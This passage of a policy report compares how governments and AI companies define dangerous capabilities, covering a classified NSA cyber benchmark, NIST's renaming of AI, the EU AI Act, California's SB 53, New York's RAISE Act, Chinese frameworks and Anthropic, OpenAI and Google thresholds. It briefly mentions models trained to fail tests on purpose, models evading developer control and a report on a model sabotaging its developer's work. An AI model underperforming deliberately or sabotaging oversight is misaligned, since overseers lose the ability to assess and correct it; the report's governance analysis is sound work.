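The same analysis identifies several possible gaps in coverage. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. But the administration has not always relied on voluntary cooperation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Bills before Congress would require some pre-release testing.

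The agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the voluntary framework. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden...* (2026) that the framework was finished in August but the government had not published it, so outsiders could not see the test or the terms on which companies would submit their models.

### The argument over secrecy

The order does not explain why the benchmark is classified. One good reason for secrecy is that a public test would show adversaries which abilities American officials worry about most, and perhaps which defences they consider weak. The AI Safety Institute's 2025 draft had already acknowledged that some information was too sensitive to publish. It recommended that government agencies study sensitive misuse risks in classified settings, and it allowed developers to share some details only with national security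 authorities.

The other reason is that developers can train for a public test. If the questions or answers get into a model's training data, its score may rise without a matching rise in ability, so the institute told testers to avoid such overlap. A developer that wanted to escape designation could also train a model to fail the known tasks while keeping the underlying skill.

These reasons are stronger for hiding the test questions than for hiding everything else. Examination boards keep their questions secret until the exam but publish the syllabus and the marking scheme. The NSA could similarly publish its definition of an advanced cyber capability, how many attempts and which tools a model gets, and how reliable the scores are. Publishing the threshold would be riskier if it revealed that a particular kind of attack had become possible.

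The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch a mistake. Authority under the order is a little less concentrated than this suggests, because the Treasury and CISA share the job of developing the benchmark. But all three belong to the same administration, and the order requires no outside check on their work.

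The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's national security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and experience of AI and cybersecurity, and they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation accepts that another layer of review would take time and money, but it considers this manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none.

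Independent assessors could catch errors in the benchmark without making it public. But because they would also work in secret, researchers abroad would still be unable to compare results. A foreign institute that disagreed with the NSA about a model could not tell whether the two had used different tests or different thresholds, and it could not adopt the American test.

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, welcomed the order but raised similar concerns in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, compiled by Rosen and O'Brien. Rosen noted that the order does not specify which factors will determine the threshold or how much of this the government will make public. Her colleague Theo Bearman saw no apparent role for independent evaluators and doubted that government testers alone could keep up with the number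 of new models. He recommended rules that would give qualified outside testers access to the models.

Bearman also wanted the designation to cover models that pose chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers, and models that can speed up AI research by themselves. Otherwise the government might not notice a danger outside cybersecurity until it had caused harm. O'Brien added that companies often use their most capable models internally long before release and may never release some of them. The order's access period is timed to a planned release, so he asked the NSA to consider internal models explicitly.

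The 30 days may also be too short. Bearman noted that some outside evaluators who work with AI companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time they were given. The order allows a maximum of 30 days, so a developer could offer less. A low score after a short review could simply mean that the testers ran out of time.

### NIST's change from "AI" to "super intelligence"

In autumn 2026, NIST began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or "SI", in its documents. The change came from the president, not from any new finding about the technology. Trump proposed the name in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, and *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) reported his plan the same day. The next day, *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (ABC News, 2026) reported that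 the State Department had ordered diplomats in its international organisations bureau to use the new term.

*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump also held a poll on his social media site. Of more than 50,000 votes, 65 per cent favoured "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". On 29 September he signed the resulting Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which cited no other consultation. In a fact sheet, the government argued that the old name, "artificial intelligence", implied that the tools merely copy human thinking.

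The order renames AI "super intelligence" but doesn't change its legal definition. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that the new term covers whatever federal law already defines as AI, which is any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This includes a program that recommends films. Agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old term.

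NIST adopted the new term quickly. Its general page on AI had been retitled *Super intelligence* (2017) by 30 September 2026, though it still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework", whose name had not changed. New documents use the new term, including *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, NIST's draft on measuring how much these systems help people with a task. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some other agencies still used "AI".

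NIST's testing centre has had three names in under two years. It was the AI Safety Institute until 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's consortium of outside organisations also dropped "Safety" from its name and became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. NIST attributed that change to the group's broader goals, including AI innovation and adoption (The National, 2026).

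The removal of "safety" from the centre's name reflects a change in its work. The U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI tasks that included testing adversaries' AI systems for hidden weaknesses, opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and helping to ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". Control of the centre may also be changing. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

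For now, the new term is a manageable nuisance for anyone comparing American documents with foreign ones. European law and the main international standards still refer to "AI", and because the American legal definition has not changed, a reader can replace "SI" with "AI". Dickey's analysis for privacy professionals, *AI by any other name?*, describes the change as a terminology challenge for companies' governance programmes. A company that works in several countries may have to use one word in reports to federal agencies and another everywhere else.

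A greater difficulty is that "superintelligence" usually refers, as Giella notes, to a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. A European official who reads about "SI-driven uplift" could reasonably assume that NIST is studying such a system, when the draft also covers ordinary chatbots. An official searching for American guidance on "AI" could miss the document.

"SI" and "AI" may not remain interchangeable. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition of SI for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the definition of AI. Wiley warns that federal terms could diverge from those in international standards and state laws. If Congress defined SI more narrowly than AI, an American finding about "SI systems" and a European finding about "AI systems" could concern different sets of models.

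## The legal terms of the EU, California and China

The EU and California regulate many of the models that concerned American officials, but they use different terms. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on models with "systemic risk", while California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) makes large developers assess "catastrophic risk". The nearest Chinese equivalents are two sets of voluntary guidance. A company that offers one model in all three places must therefore work out what each term covers and when it applies.

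### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act, like Guide 51, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an unofficial copy of part of the EU's code of practice, lists three more features that a risk must have to be systemic. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the model. The impact can come from the model's wide use, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

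The European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the technology improves. If dozens of ordinary models can write a convincing fraudulent email, that ability does not create a systemic risk under this definition, even if criminals use it every day.

The Commission uses computing power to decide which models to look at first. As a guide, it treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. It allows exceptions for unusually narrow models that meet these criteria and unusually versatile models that do not.

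The threshold for systemic risk is much higher. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is not among the most advanced, and if the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent.

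The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls the figure an "initial threshold" that officials should adjust over time and supplement with tests of models' abilities. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the extra duties. When the code came out in 2025, they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years.

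The number of models above the threshold was already growing by spring 2026. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Amendments to the Act that July left the threshold unchanged. A higher threshold would exempt companies whose models are no longer near the frontier, but frequent changes would make it harder for a company planning a model two years ahead to know which rules will apply.

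The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models itself, require safeguards and have a model withdrawn, as the Commission explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The office says it prefers to start with technical discussions.

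### Four risks and the tiers that companies set

The Act describes the duties only in general terms, so the EU published a more detailed code of practice. Signing it is voluntary. Following the code is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the Act, although the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes that this is not conclusive evidence.

The code's safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must assess:

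- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model helps to cause
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks that a model makes possible
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The first and third are dual-use risks in the research-ethics sense. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the chapter suggests many areas to start with, from privacy to the environment.

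For each of the four risks, a company must define measurable "systemic risk tiers", with at least one higher than the model has reached. It must base the tiers on what a model can do, though it may also use the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. The company also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

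Suppose a company defines its second cyber tier as success in 50 per cent of a set of realistic network exercises, and its current model succeeds in 20 per cent. The company must already have said which safeguards it would add at 50 per cent and roughly when it expects to get there. It must also leave a safety margin, because its testers may not have brought out the model's full ability, so it may decide to add the safeguards at 40 per cent.

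A company may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable by a standard it sets itself. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the main protection is that the company fixes its tiers beforehand, so it cannot quietly relax them when a release date approaches. But another company could set its second tier at 80 per cent on easier exercises and still follow the code, so "Tier 2" would mean different things in the two companies' reports.

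Tiers based on ability also do not specify how much harm to expect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), reporting on a meeting about risk tiers, recommended numerical estimates where possible and systematic qualitative modelling elsewhere. It favoured numerical estimates because they show how much risk a system poses and how much a safeguard reduces it. The code requires risk estimates but accepts qualitative ones.

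The chapter does settle some vocabulary. It uses "risk modelling" instead of "threat modelling" to avoid confusion with the cybersecurity term. It also defines "non-state external threats" in unusual detail, which lets companies protecting their models from theft plan for the same attacker. The term means attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to 1 million euros on the operation.

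### Catastrophic risk in California

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. For example, a model qualifies if its developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train it and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

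Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, lawmakers wanted to cover the largest companies and the riskiest models without burdening smaller firms. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that lawmakers narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The revenue threshold was originally $100 million, and an earlier version also covered models below the computing threshold and required independent audits from 2030.

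A catastrophic risk in SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
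- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The words "single incident" exclude large losses that add up across separate incidents. If criminals used a model to steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people in separate frauds, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no one theft would come near the threshold. Falls in share prices also do not count as property damage.

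The law also sets a baseline by excluding risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore compare its model with a textbook but not with a rival's chatbot, which prevents one version of the "boiling frog" problem.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

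Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date and intended uses. The law's fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. A start-up with little revenue could therefore train one of the world's largest models without publishing an assessment of catastrophic risk.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish and follow a procedure for managing risks. Unlike the EU's code, it does not require the developer to withhold a model whose risks are unacceptable. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should carry out the law, describes this approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state lets them design their own risk management and then checks what they say about it.

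The checking is still at an early stage. According to Singer and colleagues, California has not yet decided how detailed the frameworks should be, which companies the rules should cover or how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and to prepare for AI that automates AI research. Until California decides how much detail it expects, one company could describe its threshold with a test and a score, and another could give only general intentions.

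State officials cannot change the definitions on their own, but from 1 January 2027 the Department of Technology must review them every year and recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider federal and international thresholds, and it should prefer definitions that people outside the company can verify. The National Security Agency's classified benchmark would not meet that last criterion.

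### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but objected that it was not specific enough and announced an agreement to amend it. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, bringing the act into line with California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

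The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's definitions of frontier model, large frontier developer and catastrophic risk almost word for word, but differs in administration. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services and help pay for the office that supervises them. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each, and the office may add reporting requirements.

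Shared definitions let a company write one assessment for both states. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* still counts the New York law as another unique state standard, partly because of the shorter deadline. Illinois has gone further in one respect, as its SB 315 requires assessments by outside evaluators, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS.

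### China's two frameworks

China has binding rules for AI services offered to the public, including security assessments for some of them. But its closest counterparts to "systemic risk" and "catastrophic risk" come from voluntary guidance.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* appeared in September 2025 under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. It sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use and those that affect society more widely. The risks it covers include the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and people's loss of control over advanced AI. It grades risks by how capable a system is, where people use it and how widely. A modest model that runs part of a power grid could therefore deserve more attention than a stronger one that writes advertisements.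 The Chinese word *anquan*, translated as "safety" in the title, also means "security", so a translator has to choose between two terms that English-speaking assessors often distinguish.

The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) is closer to the frameworks of American AI companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote it for developers of general-purpose models. It uses two kinds of threshold. A "red line" marks an intolerable risk, and a "yellow line" is an early warning. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model normally and keep monitoring it. Between the two lines, it should strengthen safeguards and control who has access. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

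An assessor places a model in a zone by considering the setting it will run in, the source of the threat and the ability that would enable the harm. The same model could fall in different zones if one company gave it to vetted laboratories and another published its weights. The EU's tiers can also reflect these factors, but each company chooses its own tiers, whereas the Shanghai framework proposes lines for the whole field.

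Shanghai AI Laboratory tried the method on models available in mid-2025. Its technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, found that none had crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. These results are now mainly of historical interest because newer models are far better at hacking.

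### Three models under seven sets of rules

The table applies these rules to three imaginary models. The first and third are general-purpose language models. The second is a specialised biology model that is trained on sequence data such as DNA and produces only sequences. The table also includes the reporting rule in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, and the classified test under President Trump's Executive Order 14409.

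| Rule | General model, 3 × 10^25 operations | Biology model, 2 × 10^23 operations | General model, 2 × 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Yes, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Probably not, because it is too narrow | Yes, unless the developer rebuts the presumption |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | Yes; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
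| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No | Yes, if developed, deployed or operating in New York; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Executive Order 14110, reporting rule (rescinded) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409, covered frontier model | Unknown, because the threshold is secret | Unknown, though unlikely if it cannot write code | Unknown, because the threshold is secret |
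| China, AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (voluntary) | Depends on use, ability and scale | Depends on use, ability and scale | Depends on use, ability and scale |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (voluntary) | Depends on the assessment | Outside its main scope | Depends on the assessment |

The biology model used 2 × 10^23 operations, twice the level at which the Commission starts to treat models as general-purpose. But it does not produce language, images or video, and it cannot do a wide range of tasks. The Commission can designate smaller models, but only general-purpose ones, so that power does not cover this model. Of the seven rules, only the rescinded American one clearly required the model's developer to report anything.

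The smaller general model has extra legal duties in the EU but none under the California and New York laws. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed about fifteen models in this group, between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and only three above 10^26. The largest model meets the computing tests in all three jurisdictions. Only its developer and the American government could find out whether it is also a covered frontier model.

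None of this ranks the three models by danger, and the biology model might worry a virologist more than either of the others.

### What the mismatch costs

For the developer of the largest model, the main burden is repeated work. CSIS found that the laws are largely similar in procedure, since nearly all require a published framework, a risk assessment and safeguards. They differ in which models, harms and incidents they cover, and those differences affect what testers have to measure.

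The EU and California definitions differ on cyberattacks, for example. California's covers an attack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The EU's also covers a model that helps human attackers, including by lowering the barriers to entry. A test in which the model works alone would suit California's definition, but the EU assessment may also need an uplift trial. If a criminal gang directed a model at every step of an attack that caused $2 billion in damage, the EU's definition would cover that risk, but California's, as worded, would not.

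The tests for weapons also differ. A model that brought complete novices up to the level of a good student might meet the EU code's test of significantly lowering the barriers to entry without giving the "expert-level assistance" that California's test requires. Its developer could then truthfully report a serious biological risk to the EU and none to California, and a journalist who compared the reports might think one of them was false.

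The rules also differ on how quickly incidents must be reported and which ones count. If a model escaped its developer's control and someone died as a result, New York would require a report within 72 hours, the EU's code within ten days and California within 15. If one person died because a user had misused the model, the death could count as a serious incident in the EU, but the New York and California laws would normally not require a report, because the model had not escaped control, nobody had stolen its weights and the harm was far below their casualty thresholds.

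The laws can also leave gaps when one company builds on another's model. Suppose the first company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and a second company adds 2 × 10^25 of its own. Under the Commission's guidelines, the second company does not normally become responsible as a provider, because it used less than a third of the original computing power. In California, the combined total makes the result a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", so the second company could argue that it is not a frontier developer, which might leave the model without one.

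Gaps in the rules are more serious than repeated work. A large company can afford to write a second report, and it bears most of the cost. But when no rule applies to a model, officials may not learn that it needed testing.

### Sharing evidence instead of triggers

Laws with different purposes do not necessarily need the same trigger. The EU wants to keep unacceptable risks off its market, while California mainly wants information. Each could keep its own threshold if both accepted the same test results, just as a lorry driver can check a bridge's weight limit and a narrow street's length limit against one data sheet.

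The laws already allow some of this. In California, a developer can publish the required information in its system card, the report that companies usually release with a model. Both states may accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule, if one appears. Companies that sign the EU's code can refer to reports they have already given the AI Office, need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and may be able to rely on international standards.

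METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, has drafted a template for a company framework that draws on both the EU's code and SB 53, though it warns that the template may not fully comply with either. The template still suggests that a company can describe its process once and add what each law requires. The shared part could record the model version, test conditions, tools, number of attempts and results, and separate pages could apply each legal definition to this information.

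Confidentiality makes this harder. The AI Office receives a company's unredacted framework but must protect confidential information. SB 53 allows California to send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign regulators. New York's office may share reports more broadly, with "other governmental entities". For now, the simplest way to get the same evidence to the AI Office and California is for the developer to send it to both. The developer can't do this with the National Security Agency's results unless the agency releases them.

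Sharing evidence would save the developer of the largest model a good deal of work, but it would not help with the biology model, because no law in the table requires its developer to produce any. To cover that model, at least one government would need a trigger for specialised models, such as the lower computing threshold for biological data that the United States dropped in 2025.

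## How AI companies define a dangerous capability

The EU and California require the largest AI developers to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, but each developer chooses its own thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google published such frameworks before these laws took effect and have revised them since.

A capability threshold in these documents is usually a sentence or two. Two thresholds can sound alike but differ in any of five ways: who gets help from the model, what baseline the company compares that help with, what the person is trying to do, how much help is enough to meet the threshold, and whether the company judges the model before or after adding safeguards.

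### The thresholds now in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers "non-novel" weapons, meaning kinds that already exist. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use such a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

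The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's example of a baseline for this comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic gives no baseline for the lower threshold, and the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks.

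OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives "novices" meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which includes a recent biology graduate but excludes a complete beginner. A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the laboratory work on a biological threat without people.

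OpenAI's cyber thresholds depend mainly on what the model can do by itself. A model reaches High if it removes obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

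Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, uses "critical capability levels" as its main thresholds. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats if it helps "low to medium resourced actors" enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A lower "tracked capability level" covers harm that is significant but not severe. The cyber level covers help with high-impact attacks and does not specify the attacker. Google compares all of these with a world without generative AI.

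| Threshold | Who gets help | Baseline | Task | How much help counts | Before or after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel chemical or biological weapons | People with basic technical training | Not stated | Make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | "Significantly help" | Before, by implication |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-funded team with recent PhD graduates | The best AI models of 2023, as an example | Design and use a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Before, by implication |
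| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | Create a known threat | "Meaningful" help | Before |
| OpenAI, Critical in biology and chemistry | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Not stated | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the work on a biological threat without people | Enough to make it possible | Before |
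| Google, tracked level for CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Carry out an attack in one of Google's scenarios | Material risk of significant but not severe harm | Before |
| Google, critical level for CBRN | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Carry out an attack in one of Google's scenarios | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Before |
| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
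| OpenAI, High in cyber | Not stated | Existing obstacles to large-scale attacks | Attack reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws | Automates the work | Before |
| OpenAI, Critical in cyber | Nobody, because the model works alone | Not stated | Exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems, or carry out a new kind of attack | Needs no human help, or only a general goal | Before |
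| Google, critical level for cyber | Not stated | No generative AI | Carry out high-impact attacks | Additional expected harm at severe scale | Before |

The companies describe attackers in different terms. Anthropic's lower threshold and OpenAI's High level depend on the attacker's training, while Google's CBRN levels depend on the attacker's resources, a term Google does not define. A retired virologist with no money might count as a low-resourced actor under Google's framework but would not count as a novice under OpenAI's.

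No company puts a number on how much help a model must give before its capability counts as dangerous. OpenAI defines the harm it is trying to prevent as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. That is far above California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion. Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 critique by a member of the Oxford research organisation GovAI.

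All three companies judge a model's ability separately from its safeguards. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons. Google first assesses inherent risk, before safeguards, and then the residual risk that remains with them. Anthropic defines its thresholds by what a model can do and estimates the remaining risk in reports it publishes every three to six months. A model can therefore reach a threshold even if its public version would refuse to give dangerous help.

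Other companies have used different kinds of rule. In August 2025, xAI required its finished systems to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. That limit applies to models with safeguards in place, so a highly capable model could pass if it refused reliably. Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model might avoid that level if attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

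### One trial result, three frameworks

Suppose a company recruits 300 people with biology degrees and gives them harmless tasks that stand in for creating a known biological threat. A third of them use only tools from 2021, a third also have a free chatbot, and a third have the company's new model instead of the chatbot. The success rates are 10, 28 and 30 per cent. The company repeats the trial with experienced specialists and finds that the new model does not help them.

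Under OpenAI's framework, the participants are novices and should be compared with the first group. The model raises their success rate by 20 percentage points, so OpenAI would probably class it as High. It would not be Critical on this evidence, because it did not help the specialists. But OpenAI would still have to decide whether 20 points is "meaningful". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the threshold could refer to enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them.

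The participants also fit Anthropic's lower threshold, which does not specify a baseline for comparison. The model adds 20 points compared with the first group but only two compared with the chatbot group. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant risks "in absolute terms" even when a model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. That supports using the first comparison, but the threshold does not require it. Anthropic would also need evidence about using the weapon, because its threshold covers both making and using one, while OpenAI's covers only creating the threat.

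Google would also compare the model with the first group, but would then have to convert the 20 points into expected harm. If ten such people attempted an attack each year, and the trial predicted their success accurately, the model would lead to two additional successful attacks a year. If one person tried every ten years, it would lead to one additional successful attack every 50 years. The first estimate could put the model at Google's critical level, while the second might put it only at the tracked level or below both. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls such estimates "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical and empirical data.

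The frameworks disagree more clearly about cyberattacks. Suppose another model helps computer science graduates break into well-defended test networks, but a person has to direct every step, and professionals gain nothing from it. Google could place this model at its critical level if the expected harm were severe enough. OpenAI would probably not class it as High, because both examples in that threshold involve automation. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. The commentary on OpenAI's framework makes a related objection, that AI could greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work.

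OpenAI might even reach two different verdicts on the same model, because it has a separate document for meeting legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. That document includes the risk that a model will enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", which could cover a model that helps graduates without automating anything. Anthropic also deals separately with laws such as California's SB 53, and its main policy uses "catastrophic risk" without adopting any law's definition. GovAI's critic considers such separate documents unnecessary and tentatively welcomes Google's apparent decision not to write one.

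### Safeguards without a confirmed threshold

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. It had not established that the model had reached the relevant threshold, but said it could not rule this out.

That uncertainty mattered because, under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, a model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The company therefore had to add protection unless it could show that the model did not need it. The stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, include programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, and tighter security for the model's weights.

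OpenAI did something similar two months later, in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks online, as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In June, its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* had already announced that the company expected its upcoming models to reach High in biology.

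Failing to rule out a dangerous capability is different from finding that a model has it. Suppose a company sets its threshold for danger at an increase of 20 percentage points in novices' success rate. In a small trial, the increase is 14 points, with a confidence interval of 4 to 24. The estimate is below the threshold, but the true figure could be above it, so the company cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold. A larger trial might narrow the interval to between 10 and 18 points, which would let the company rule it out. If the interval were instead 22 to 30, the company could say that the model had reached the threshold.

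Even with more participants, testers may not bring out a model's full ability, so OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The findings "reached" and "not ruled out" can justify the same safeguards, but they support different claims about the model. A government that counted every model with ASL-3 safeguards as a proven biological danger would have misclassified Claude Opus 4. A company that wants to avoid safeguards has a reason to run better tests if "not ruled out" is enough to require them, but it benefits from weak tests if only "reached" is enough.

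As models improve, it can become harder to rule out that they have crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that this judgement was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

### From "cannot rule out" to "reached"

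OpenAI's Astra is a rare case in which a company published both findings about the same model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the unreleased model had done well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI isolated the test environments more strictly, added monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

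On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data. So the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than an earlier OpenAI model and also found two unreported flaws. In separate work led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

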